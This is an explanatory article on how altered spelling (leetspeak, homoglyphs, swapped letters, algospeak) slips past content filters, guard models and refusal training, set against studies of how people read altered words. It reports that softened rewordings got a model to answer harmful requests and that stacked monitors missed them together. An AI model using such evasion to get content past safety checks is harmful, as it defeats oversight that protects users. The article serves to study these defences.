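# Altered Spelling and AI Safety Classifiers: Why Machines Miss What People Can Read

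## How altered spelling reaches a safety classifier

Orthographic obfuscation means changing the written form of a word so that people can still read it but software may not recognize it, such as writing "b4nana" for "banana". People alter spelling because they type in a hurry, because it is funny, because their friends do it, or because they want to get a message past an automated filter. The last reason matters to AI safety because safety classifiers, models that label text as harmful or acceptable, now make many of the decisions about what may appear online and which requests a chatbot should answer. A classifier that flags every use of "banana" may still miss "b4nana", which readers usually understand easily.

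### Where harmful text can be stopped

Social media platforms use classifiers to check posts before other people see them. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes how this works on one large platform. For written text, automated systems start with keyword lists to find variations of banned terms, and they use language-processing models for words that are offensive only in some contexts. The company has also begun to use large language models. The software removes a post when it detects a violation with high confidence and sends less certain cases to a human moderator. If it finds nothing, the post is published. People may still catch the post later if users report it or it becomes popular enough for review, but a respelled word that passes the automated check has usually passed the only check before publication. The platform has too much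 content for people to review all of it. IT-Online reports that TikTok removed 184.0 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, 178.0 million of them through automated detection, and later reinstated 8.8 million.

A guard model is a safety classifier that screens what goes into a language model, what comes out, or both. OpenAI's safety documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a monitor that checks the text and pictures a user supplies, blocks generation if they violate policy, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once alongside a conversation. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), these are its own Claude models, prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes an external guard as independent of the model and easy to update, but limited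 to the text and able to judge a response only after the model has written it. If a user types "b4nana", a guard at the input receives that spelling, while a guard at the output may receive "banana" if the model has understood the request and answers in ordinary spelling.

Finally, the language model itself can refuse a request. Refusal training teaches it to do so, commonly through fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide further training. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) calls such measures internal safeguards, as opposed to external ones such as guard models. The same network interprets the request and produces the refusal, without a separate label. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of the text,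 falls between the internal and external approaches.

Developers generally stack these defenses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals, system-level classifiers and later offline detection around one model, and warns that the checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that such layers did not fail independently when requests were reworded, so a request that got past one was more likely to get past another. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of directness, keeping the intent the same. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Of the 344 requests that it refused when blunt but answered when softened, the best of four guard models missed 153 and the worst missed 321. Among the 21 possible pairs of seven monitors, 15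 missed the same requests more often than independent failures would predict. These requests all used normal spelling, so the result cannot be applied directly to spellings like "b4nana", but it does make it unsafe to estimate a stack's failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of its layers.

### Kinds of alteration

The table applies the main kinds of alteration to one harmless word.

| Kind | What changes | "banana" becomes |
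|---|---|---|
| Typing error | A letter is wrong, missing or doubled, usually by accident | bannana |
| Letter swap | Two neighboring letters trade places | bnaana |
| Phonetic respelling | The letters change and the sound stays | bunanna |
| Leetspeak | A digit or symbol replaces a letter that it resembles | b4nana |
| Homoglyph | A character with a different computer code replaces its double | bаnana (the first "а" is Cyrillic) |
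| Added spaces | Gaps break up the word | b a n a n a |

Researchers group these alterations in slightly different ways. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of a gaming platform's chat filter, puts phonetic spellings, added or removed letters and spacing changes in one category because the user keeps the same term and changes only its appearance. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) sorts alterations by the property the writer exploits. In its English analogues, "krazy kat" relies on sound and "fnuny sentnece" on letter order. Some alterations depend on the writing system. Chinese characters, for example, contain smaller components that a writer can separate. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a test of Chinese moderation by Wang, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of 加 ("add"), which becomes 力口 when its two halves are written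 side by side, or カロ when similar-looking Japanese letters replace them.

A reader may have no way of noticing homoglyphs. Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, explains that a computer stores a character as a string of bits, the bits correspond to a numbered code point, and a font draws a visible shape, or glyph, for that code point. Latin "a" has the code point U+0061 and Cyrillic "а" has U+0430. The two shapes are identical in many fonts, but to software they are as different as "a" and "q". Di Cristofaro also shows that people and programs can count words differently in ordinary online writing. In a short sentence with emojis and the word "love" in decorative letters, a person counts eight words, but one widely used text-analysis program counted nine and two others counted thirteen.

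Some other ways of hiding a message change more than spelling. A cipher replaces letters by a rule, so the reader must decode the message. A picture made of characters draws a word with many small symbols that aren't the word's own letters. A coded word such as "unalive", for "kill" or "die", isn't misspelled, so even a perfect spelling corrector would leave it unchanged. A reader has to know the word, and a classifier needs an up-to-date lexicon or enough context to infer the meaning. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of hostility among fans of romance games, found community slang and memes in 26.49% of the toxic passages it examined on the Chinese platform Weibo, and substitutions by sound or appearance in 5.03%. In that community, at least, correcting every altered spelling would leave most of the disguised abuse still disguised.

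Leetspeak comes from the computer bulletin boards of the 1980s, where users with "elite" status could enter restricted folders and chat rooms. According to one theory, users invented it to defeat the operators' text filters. Algospeak is a broader name for the expressions people use on social media to avoid automated moderation, real or imagined. The word blends "algorithm" and "speak" and dates from about 2021. Algospeak includes respellings and coded words, and an expression can change from one to the other, as when "le$bian" became "le dollar bean".

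### What the software receives

A simple word filter compares strings of characters, so it fails to match "b4nana" with "banana". Modern classifiers and language models fail for a different reason, which involves tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model takes as units of input. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Each piece has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of values that represents the piece in all later processing. The vocabulary comes from a large sample of text. One common method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often, so frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several.

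Take a toy vocabulary that contains every single letter and digit plus two longer pieces, "ban" and "ana". Let the tokenizer work from left to right and always take the longest piece that fits. (Real tokenizers follow other rules, but they produce the same kind of result.) Then:

- "banana" splits into **ban** and **ana**
- "b4nana" splits into **b**, **4**, **n** and **ana**

One changed character out of six has removed the token "ban" altogether and put three unrelated tokens in its place.

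Suppose a forum forbids any mention of bananas and trains a simple classifier to enforce the rule. The classifier gives each token a weight and flags a word if the weights of its tokens add up to more than 2. In the training messages, "ban" appears mostly in "banana" and occasionally in "band" or "urban", so it gets a weight of 2. The token "ana" also appears in "canal" and "analysis", so it gets 1. The tokens "b", "4" and "n" appear everywhere in harmless text and get 0. The classifier flags "banana" ("ban" + "ana") because its total is 3, but it doesn't flag "b4nana" ("b" + "4" + "n" + "ana") because its total is only 1. No training example connected the sequence "b", "4", "n" with bananas, so the classifier has almost no evidence about it. A large model takes the order and context of tokens into account and can learn that connection, but only from text in which it occurs.

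The other alterations leave different amounts of evidence, depending on where the change falls relative to token boundaries, which human readers can't see. "Bannana" splits into "ban", "n" and "ana", so it keeps both incriminating tokens and the classifier still catches it. "Bnaana" loses "ban" but keeps "ana". The spaced-out version and "bunanna" split into single letters. The Cyrillic "а" is missing from the toy vocabulary. A real tokenizer would represent a character missing from its vocabulary with a catch-all "unknown" token or, if designed to, with tokens for the character's raw bytes.

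Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the effect in real models. At the same rate of corruption, changing characters disturbed the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words. They then tested nine models that convert sentences into vectors, and scored how well the vectors still reflected similarity of meaning. The score fell roughly as e^(−kε), where ε is the share of words or characters affected and k is the rate of decline. Across the nine models, k ranged from 1.41 to 1.57 for deleted words and from 5.68 to 8.70 for changed characters. At ε = 0.1, the models would keep about 86% of their original score with words deleted, but only 42 to 57% with characters changed. Part of the difference arises because changing a tenth of all characters affects about 41% of five-letter words. The wide spread between models is harder to explain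 this way, and Tao and colleagues attribute it to differences in the models' tokenizers. The study used random changes and did not test whether models could detect harmful text.

The toy example exaggerates the problem for large language models, because they have some ability to put unusual pieces back together. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct lost only about 3% on each of two tasks when Chinese text was split into single characters but otherwise left unchanged. "B4nana" is harder because the model must join the pieces and also treat "4" as an "a". An old and popular respelling may cause less trouble than a new one of the same kind. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokenizer trained on web text full of the typo "teh" is more likely to give it a token of its own, and a model can then learn what that token means as it would for any other word.

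### Measuring the failures

A classifier's false negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable items it flags. If it misses 20 of 100 harmful messages, its false negative rate is 20%, no matter how many acceptable messages it also checks. Both rates depend on someone's judgment of what counts as harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model, attributes a substantial share of that model's apparent errors to labels that are ambiguous or arguably wrong. The rates also depend on how unusable answers are scored. When a language model acting as moderator returns an answer that a program cannot parse, Wang and colleagues count it as a false negative if the item was harmful, but never count it as a false positive.

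Most classifiers produce a score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which the software flags an item. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but wrongly flags more innocent users, so the false negative rate falls as the false positive rate rises. A classifier that flagged everything would have a false negative rate of zero, so many studies report detection at a fixed false positive rate. Karne sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts (100 false alarms), then keeps that threshold while measuring how much harm the monitor catches.

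Another common summary, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It can be high even when detection is poor. The guard model WildGuard reached an AUROC of 0.96 on Karne's indirect requests but flagged only 54% of them at the 1% threshold.

When an operator sets a threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate, that rate holds for the text used to set it, which is mostly in ordinary spelling. If harmless messages with unusual spelling score higher, the false-alarm rate for people who write that way will exceed 1%. A test therefore needs harmless messages with altered spelling as well as harmful ones.

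The flip rate is the share of decisions that change when only the spelling changes. Measuring it requires matched pairs, with each item tested once in its original form and once altered. It can reveal instability that the error rates hide. Suppose a classifier catches 80 of 100 harmful messages in standard spelling. After respelling, it misses 20 of those 80 but catches 5 that it missed before. The false negative rate rises by 15 points, from 20% to 35%, but 25 of the 100 decisions have flipped. Wang and colleagues report a related measure. Across 176,916 matched comparisons with 12 language models, accuracy on a four-way labeling task fell by only 5.0 percentage points, but the models kept just 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original text. Both figures can be true because many wrong answers became right. If the models started near 65% accuracy, as they did on a smaller,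 balanced part of the test, they lost about 16 percentage points on items they had got right and gained about 11 on items they had got wrong. Those gains are also a sign of instability, because only the spelling had changed.

Tests of refusals likewise need two measures. OpenAI's safety overview of its GPT-6 Astra model, for example, covers both whether the model handles unsafe requests safely and whether it needlessly refuses harmless ones. A further complication, absent from post moderation, is that a model that fails to understand a respelled request may neither refuse it nor give useful help. Counting every missing refusal as a success for the attacker would therefore overstate the danger, so Karne's procedure also checks the answers. For 297 of the 344 requests that the model answered only in softer wording, two independent graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

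### When a test is fair

These numbers mean little unless people can still understand the altered text. If an alteration turns a threat into gibberish, a classifier that lets it through has made no mistake, because the text no longer threatens anyone. Wang and colleagues designed their test around this condition. They show a Chinese phrase broken into components so thoroughly that readers would struggle to identify it, and argue that failures on such strings reveal little about moderation. They inspected each substitution in their own data, then asked two annotators to name the original character behind each of 572 altered forms, and the annotators got 99.13% right.

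That check is stronger than many studies attempt, but it used only two people, who identified single characters at leisure rather than reading whole altered messages at normal speed. Reading a whole message could be easier because of context, or harder if many characters are changed. People can also disagree about how to label a message. When two annotators independently audited the labels of all 980 items, their agreement before discussion was only 0.333, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier's error on a respelled message is evidence of a gap between people and machines only to the extent that people read the same message correctly and agree on how to label it.

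## Experiments on how people read altered words

In the early 2000s, a paragraph of jumbled text circulated on the internet with the claim that researchers at Cambridge University had found letter order to be unimportant in reading. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) point out that nobody at Cambridge had done such research, but the claim seemed true because people could read the paragraph. Their short study, *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tested it.

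Rawlinson's 1976 PhD thesis at Nottingham University, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, describes about 36 experiments in which adults and children read text with scrambled, reversed or missing letters. One version of the text kept the first two and last two letters of every word and shuffled the rest. Another replaced the middle letters with x's, so comparing the two showed how much the misplaced letters still helped readers. Rawlinson concluded that readers identify middle letters largely regardless of their position, and that groups of letters matter as units only at the beginning and end of a word. Reviewers rejected the papers based on the thesis.

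### The cost of swapped letters

Rayner and colleagues asked 30 students at the University of Durham to read 80 sentences while an eye tracker recorded where they looked and for how long. Two neighboring letters had changed places in every content word longer than four letters, which made up about 40% of all words. The table gives the students' reading speed and number of fixations, or moments when the eye rests on one spot.

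| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Fixations per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | problem | 255 | 10.4 |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11.4 |
| End | problme | 189 | 12.6 |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 13.0 |

The students answered comprehension questions accurately, though half said they had not understood a few words. Averages over whole sentences also understate how much each altered word slowed reading, because most words were intact. If the whole delay fell on the altered words, a swap inside a word added about 0.07 seconds and a swap at the beginning about a third of a second. Compounds are harder to read when the swap crosses the boundary between their parts, as in "susnhine", than when it falls within one part, as in "sunhsine".

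Replacing letters makes text much harder to read than moving them does. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when letters inside or at the end of words were replaced with similar-looking ones, and rose to 2.5 times normal when the replacements were at the beginning. With dissimilar letters, reading time tripled, or quadrupled if the change was at the beginning ("fyoblem" for "problem"). Comprehension also suffered, except when the new letters were inside the word and looked like the old ones.

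Most people find "b4nana" easier to read than "fyoblem", even though those figures seem to imply that leetspeak, which consists entirely of replacements, should be hard to read. A different kind of experiment helps explain why "b4nana" is easier.

### Digits that look like letters

Masked priming measures whether a string of characters starts the recognition of a word before the reader is aware of having seen it. Each trial has four steps:

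1. A row of # signs appears on a screen for half a second.
2. A string called the prime replaces it for about a twentieth of a second, too briefly for most people to notice.
3. A second string, the target, appears in the same place and hides the prime.
4. The participant presses one button if the target is a real word and another if it isn't, as fast as possible.

Readers answer sooner if the prime has already triggered recognition of the target word. Experimenters can therefore compare primes by their effect on response times, without asking readers what they saw.

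Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008), in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, used this method with Spanish students who had no knowledge of leetspeak. In the first experiment, with 28 students, response times were 4 milliseconds longer after "M4T3R14L" than after "MATERIAL", a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A second experiment, with 24 students, added an essential control, primes with digits or symbols that don't resemble the letters they replace.

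| Prime shown before "MATERIAL" | Mean response time (ms) |
|---|---|
| The word itself | 558 |
| Look-alike digits (M4T3R14L) | 563 |
| Look-alike symbols (such as € for E) | 556 |
| Other digits (M6T2R76L) | 599 |
| Other symbols | 581 |
| Other letters (MOTURUOL) | 607 |

Digits that look like letters gave a 36-millisecond advantage over other digits in the same positions, so the benefit came from the resemblance. Symbols that resemble letters worked just as well. However, the experiment measured only the first moments of recognition, after which the students saw the intact word. A page full of leetspeak could still tire readers, even if they begin to recognize each word quickly.

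English readers show the same pattern, except when the replacements are other letters. Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2013), in *Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, tested 37 students on words such as "abandon". The students took 509 milliseconds after the prime "484NDON", close to the 504 after "ABANDON" and well below the 530 after "676NDON". When letters were the replacements, resemblance hardly mattered. The students took 519 milliseconds after "HRHNDON", with H for A and R for B, and 527 after "DWDNDON", with letters of quite different shapes, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Kinoshita and colleagues explain the result by competition between interpretations. H is itself a letter, so readers have a better interpretation of it than A, but a reader who expects only letters has no better interpretation of 4 than A. The result wasn't due to 4 looking more like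 A than H does, because the same students found the two equally easy to confuse with A in a separate test.

If that is right, replacing a letter with a digit can change the computer's input greatly but the reader's only slightly, while replacing it with another ordinary letter confuses both.

Psychologists disagree about whether knowledge of words helps people read a 4 as an A. Perea and colleagues favored feedback, in which a partly recognized word sends a signal back to the letter level, so that the odd character is read as a letter. Their later work seemed to support this. People judged whether a target matched a string shown earlier. Replacing letters with similar-looking digits in a string shown before the target helped when the target was an invented word (V35Z3D before VESZED), but replacing digits with similar-looking letters didn't help when the target was a number (9ES7E2 before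 935732). Feedback would explain this difference if it were available for letters but not for digits.

Kinoshita and Lagoutaris (2010), in *Priming by NUMB3R5 Does Not Involve Top-Down Feedback*, found a simpler reason: six random digits are hard to remember. With strings of four items, the effect was equally strong for digits and invented words. With six, unpronounceable letter strings such as "OIAUEQ" produced the same result as digit strings. The effect was also as strong for single letters, where there is no word to provide feedback, as for three-letter words. So people don't seem to need word knowledge for the early conversion of 4 into A. They may still use it later, along with context, when deciding what a doubtful string means.

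### Respellings that keep the sound

In reading experiments, the closest match to a phonetic respelling such as "bunanna" is a misspelling that sounds like the original word. Its control is a misspelling that changes the same letters without keeping the sound. Blythe, Dickins and colleagues (2020), in *The role of phonology in lexical access in teenagers with a history of dyslexia*, used sets such as "church", "cherch" and "charch". In their first experiment, 88 teenagers, 32 of them with a history of dyslexia, silently read sentences containing one such word while an eye tracker recorded their reading. All four groups, younger and older, with and without dyslexia, read "cherch" faster than "charch", so sound helps even in silent reading.

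Blythe and colleagues deliberately wrote sentences that made the altered word easy to guess, because a string like "bewl" could be impossible to identify alone. In "Gareth threw the rugby bewl to his friend who caught it", the reader hardly needs the letters of "ball". The results show that preserving a word's sound speeds up reading when the context makes the word easy to guess, but they don't show how well this works in a short message with little context.

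Readers can also miss an altered spelling when it sounds like the correct word. In *Phonological Recoding in Error Detection*, Van Assche, Duyck and Hartsuiker (2013) asked Dutch children to find spelling mistakes. The children overlooked "wein", which sounds like "wijn" (wine), more often than "wijg", and the difference shrank as their spelling improved. *The Changing Role of Phonology in Reading Development*, a review, describes an experiment in which adults were asked whether a word named a flower. They often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose", and did so more often than "robs".

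Evidence from masked priming is much weaker for sound than for shape. *Masked phonological priming effects in English* (Brysbaert and Rastle, 2005) reviewed a dispute of more than 15 years over whether sound-based priming exists. In one experiment reported in *Orthographic and Phonological Priming Effects in the Same–Different Task*, people matched "CULT" to an earlier "cult" in 451 milliseconds after the prime "cult", 485 after "kult" and 487 after "nult", so keeping the sound saved only 2 milliseconds. Participants had little reason to use sound, because they only had to judge whether two strings were the same. Still, the contrast with "M4T3R14L" suggests that look-alike characters help from the first moments of reading, while a sound-alike spelling helps mostly a little later, once the reader is looking for a meaning.

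### How a reader might recover the word

Early models of word recognition assigned each letter to a numbered slot. These models can't explain why "jugde" looks more like "judge" than "jupte" does. Both have wrong letters in the third and fourth slots, yet people take longer to reject "jugde" as a nonword and more often mistake it for a real word. Several newer theories try to explain this and the other results above.

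Readers may tolerate swapped letters because the visual system registers which letters are present more precisely than where they are. The G in "jugde" would then also count as weak evidence for a G one place to the right. This fits the finding that swaps inside a word do the least harm, since letters with neighbors on both sides are crowded and harder to locate than letters next to a space. But crowding can't fully explain this pattern. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment that filled the spaces between words with # signs. The last letter lost its special importance, but the first letter kept it.

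A reader may instead store a word as **open bigrams**, which are ordered pairs of letters that need not be adjacent. "Judge" contains ten: JU, JD, JG, JE, UD, UG, UE, DG, DE and GE. "Jugde" has nine of these, all except DG, while "jupte" has only three, JU, JE and UE. This fits the fact that "jugde" looks more like a word than "jupte" does.

Words with repeated letters show where the simplest version of this theory goes wrong. "Banana" has six different pairs: BA, BN, AN, AA, NA and NN. "Bnaana" and "b4nana" contain all six, so a reader who relied only on the set of pairs couldn't tell that they had been altered. In *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition*, Adelman and Trifonova (2026) point out a similar problem with added letters. An extra letter removes none of the original pairs, so "desrign" should prime "design" as well as "design" itself does, but it doesn't. Their experiments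 partly supported the theory. As it predicts, "rjects", which lacks one of the two E's in "rejects", was a better prime than "rejecs", which lacks the only T, but this advantage disappeared when they changed the task.

Perea, Baciero and colleagues (2021), in *Do Grading Gray Stimuli Help to Encode Letter Position?*, tried to separate these two theories by shading the letters of each string from light to dark, which gave 36 students an extra clue to letter order. If "jugde" resembles "judge" only because vision registers letter positions imprecisely, the clue should have made the two easier to tell apart, but it didn't. However, swapped letters cause hardly any confusion in braille, which suggests that vision plays some part. The researchers conclude that position coding probably has an early visual stage and a later one specific to written language.

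**Tolerant letter detectors.** Neither theory explains how people read the digits, because 4 isn't one of the letters of "material" in any position. Reading digits as letters requires letter detectors that accept a range of shapes, and readers must have something like these to cope with fonts, handwriting and capitals. Kinoshita and colleagues cite experiments in which "edge" primed "EDGE" about as well as "kiss" primed "KISS", although the lowercase and capital letters look alike only in the second pair. A detector tolerant enough to treat "e" and "E" as the same letter may also accept a 3 as an E.

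**A noisy channel.** This theory treats reading as inference. The reader assumes that someone intended a word, that writing and seeing may have distorted it, and that the best guess is the word that makes the string and the context most probable together. In symbols, using Bayes's theorem:

P(word given string) ∝ P(string given word) × P(word in context)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how likely a writer would be to produce this string if they meant the word, and the second measures how well the word fits the sentence.

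In this example, which uses invented numbers, the string "h4t" can only mean "hat" or "hot". Because 4 looks like A, the probability of writing "h4t" is 0.02 if the writer meant "hat" and 0.001 if the writer meant "hot". With no context, and if both words are equally common, "hat" is 20 times as likely as "hot", a probability of about 95%. In the sentence "Careful, the soup is very h4t", the context gives "hot" a probability of 0.3 and "hat" a probability of 0.0001.

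- For "hat": 0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.000002
- For "hot": 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003

"Hot" is now 150 times as likely, a probability of over 99%, because the context outweighs the resemblance. A classifier that works from tokens may also have the context, but it doesn't receive the shapes of the characters.

Hahn, Bisk and colleagues (2019), in *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty*, tested the role of context by varying how many words contained errors. Sixteen people read 20 newspaper articles with errors in either 10% or 50% of the words. Some articles had swapped letters ("innocetn") and others had mistakes that real writers had made ("inocent"). At first reading, the readers spent 265 milliseconds on altered words and 243 on correct ones. They also read the correct words more slowly in the articles with more errors, as one would expect if readers use each word to predict the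 next and errors make prediction harder. They looked directly at more words when the errors were swaps than when they were natural misspellings, which Hahn and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar letter sequences such as the "tn" in "innocetn".

The readers still understood the articles, choosing the right answer to 72% of questions, compared with 70% in an earlier experiment with clean versions. But each question concerned one fact in an article of about 320 words, so the readers could have missed a few words and still answered correctly, whereas a moderation decision may depend on one particular word.

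These theories are compatible. Tolerant detectors could supply evidence about the letters, position coding could supply their rough order, and a calculation like the noisy channel could combine both with context. Kinoshita and colleagues acknowledge that rival models can also include competition between letters, but they prefer the noisy channel because it explains why digits don't compete when a reader expects only letters.

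### Recovering whole sentences

The experiments above infer recognition from response times, eye movements and a few questions. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, measured it more directly, as part of a project to give language software information about the look of characters. They asked six people, university employees and students with native or near-native English, to type out the original of each altered sentence. A program had replaced characters at random, at rates of up to 80%, from one of three sets:

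- an easy set, which only adds a mark above or below the letter, such as "ĉ" for "c"
- a set based on official character names, in which every replacement is some version of the same letter
- a set based on images, in which replacements have a similar shape but may be different characters, such as "b" for "h"

Each condition used 60 to 120 sentences. Eger and colleagues scored each answer by the fewest single-character corrections needed to turn it into the original, divided by the length of the longer text. Even with 80% of characters altered, participants on average got at least 93% of characters right with every set. They reproduced 75% of sentences perfectly with the easy set, compared with 72.5% of unaltered sentences, where the mistakes came from typing errors and wrong quotation marks.

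If errors fell independently, a reader who got 93% of characters right would get only about 70% of five-letter words completely right (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70). Real errors probably cluster in a few difficult words, which would leave more words intact, and a typing slip in a copied word doesn't mean that the person misread it. The image-based set was the hardest, partly because it also altered numbers. Readers can use context to work out an altered word, but rarely an altered number or name. When "3,000 workers" became "3,080", for example, a reader had no way of knowing that the number was wrong.

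Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, asked 20 people to judge text with milder changes, including added, missing, repeated and swapped letters, letters replaced by neighboring ones on the keyboard, and common misspellings. Participants saw the original next to the altered version, which made the task easier than reading the altered text alone. Someone who already knows that the word is "governor" will probably agree that "govrenor" is understandable. *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (2021) has the same limitation, since its 10 participants compared altered medical text with the original. By majority vote, they judged 87% of the samples understandable and unchanged in meaning, and they were evenly split on another 10%. For a second group of samples, with changes to whole words that were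 more likely to affect the meaning, the majority figure was only 30%.

Moradi and Samwald also tested language models on the altered text. RoBERTa, a model released in 2019, scored 93.1 on sorting questions by type. Its score fell to between 76 and 81 with most of the character changes, and to 60.5 with common misspellings. Hahn and colleagues' readers found natural misspellings easier to read than swaps, so the order of difficulty seems to differ between people and models. This comparison is loose because the misspelling test may have changed more words per question than the other tests.

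### What a few students can show

All these studies are small, and most of the participants were students. Such studies can still show that an ability exists and that one alteration is harder than another if each participant responds to many words under every condition. In Perea and colleagues' second experiment, each of the 24 students responded to 240 words under all the conditions, so each served as their own comparison and the averages are based on thousands of responses.

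Tests on so few people can't show how common the ability to read altered words is. If 39% of the population couldn't read a certain kind of altered text, a random group of six would still include none of them about one time in twenty. The same is true for a random group of 20 if 14% of the population couldn't read it. The groups tested also weren't random. Results from six members of a university are weak evidence about a platform's users, who include children, people writing in a second language and people who rarely read for pleasure.

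Practiced readers seem to differ little in how well they tolerate swapped letters. Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, gave 100 skilled adult readers tests that included spelling, vocabulary and memory, and found that the scores predicted very little about this tolerance. The readers were again university students and staff, with an average age of about 20. Lee and colleagues also review research on children, whose tolerance generally grows as they learn to read better.

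### When reading stops being easy

How easily people read altered words therefore varies widely, from no measurable delay for a hidden "M4T3R14L" to reading times four times as long for words like "fyoblem". Combining alterations can slow a reader considerably. In *Reading without spaces*, Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2019) asked 20 French students to read seven-word sentences aloud and analyzed the results of 18. The sentences appeared with or without swapped letters in three of the words, and with or without spaces between words.

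| Text | Words per minute | Key words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 157 | 98.8% |
| Swapped letters | 133 | 94.3% |
| No spaces | 103 | 85.3% |
| Swapped letters and no spaces | 72 | 69.8% |

Swapped letters alone lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, but by 15.5 points when the spaces were missing too. Each sentence stayed on screen for only four seconds, and pronouncing the altered spelling as written counted as an error. A user with more time to study a post might do better, but might also skip it. Mirault and colleagues removed spaces between words, so their figures don't directly measure the effect of adding spaces inside a word, as in "b a n a n a".

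Warrington and colleagues found that both young and older adults could understand sentences containing words with swapped letters. They tested 20 young adults and 20 people aged 65 to 76, who answered an average of 94% of questions about the sentences correctly. When later asked to circle any words they couldn't understand, 31 of the 40 participants circled none of the words with swapped letters. Swaps at the beginning of words slowed the older readers more than the younger ones, by roughly an extra half second per sentence. This extra delay came from rereading, and it disappeared in a second experiment with new participants, in which each word changed to its correct spelling as soon as the reader's eyes had passed it. The older participants were healthy, had good corrected vision and had spent almost 16 years in education, so the result may not hold for older people in general.

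Dyslexia has a clearer effect. In *Parafoveal processing and transposed‐letter effects in dyslexic reading*, Kirkby, Barrington and colleagues (2022) compared 25 university students with dyslexia and 26 without. While a student was still looking at the previous word, the next one appeared as "nearly", "enarly" or "acarly", and it changed to "nearly" when the student's eyes reached it. Students without dyslexia first rested their eyes on the word for 231 milliseconds after "enarly" and 249 after "acarly", so the right letters in the wrong order had helped them more than wrong letters. Students with dyslexia took 272 and 269 milliseconds, showing no such benefit at that stage, though one appeared in a later measure that included rereading. They also took an average of 4.3 seconds per sentence, against 2.9 for the others, but understood the sentences equally well. Because every student saw the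 correct spelling when looking directly at the word, the experiment didn't test text that stays altered, which could be harder for readers with dyslexia. University students are also probably among the more successful readers with dyslexia.

Readers who don't know a script lack the knowledge they need to recover words altered with it. Eger and colleagues' name-based set sometimes replaced "i" with the Cyrillic letter "и", which sounds like "i" in Russian. A Russian speaker may read it as "i" at once, while someone who reads only English sees a backward N. Likewise, only someone who reads Chinese could have passed the character check that Wang and colleagues gave their two annotators.

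Slang raises the same difficulty with whole words. The priming experiments used words that their participants were sure to know, and Blythe and colleagues chose sentences that made the word very easy to predict. In the noisy-channel formula, a word that the reader has never met has a probability of zero in any context, so the product is zero however closely the string resembles the word. A moderator outside an online community may not understand a respelled slang term that is obvious to its members, because the moderator would not have understood the normal spelling either.

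## Controlled tests of moderation classifiers

If a classifier misses more misspelled insults than correctly spelled ones on a real platform, spelling may not be the cause, because people who misspell insults may also write shorter messages or use newer slang. A matched test isolates the effect of spelling by comparing each message with a copy in which only the spelling has been changed.

### HateCheck

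Researchers used to test hate speech classifiers mainly by scoring them on collections of labeled posts, but a single score doesn't show which kinds of message a classifier gets wrong. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) divides 3,728 short English messages, most of them written from templates, into 29 tests, each for one feature of language. Eighteen tests contain hateful messages, and the other eleven contain harmless ones that look similar, such as posts that quote hate to condemn it. Ten trained annotators checked the labels, five for each message, and agreed almost perfectly, with an agreement score of 0.93.

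Five of the tests consist of hateful messages with altered spelling. The table gives the percentage caught by two commercial classifiers, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and by two copies of the language model BERT that Röttger and colleagues trained on different collections of tweets. The last row is calculated from their overall totals.

| Hateful messages with | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
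|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Missing letters | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Missing spaces between words | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Added spaces within words | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Leetspeak | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
| Normal spelling | 83.4 | 73.3 | 95.0 | 7.2 |

Perspective missed about 5% of the hateful messages in normal spelling and 24% of the altered ones. Altered spelling lowered the detection rate of both copies of BERT by about 26 percentage points, although one copy was better than the other at detecting hate in general. SiftNinja flagged so few messages of any kind that its results are weak evidence about the effect of spelling.

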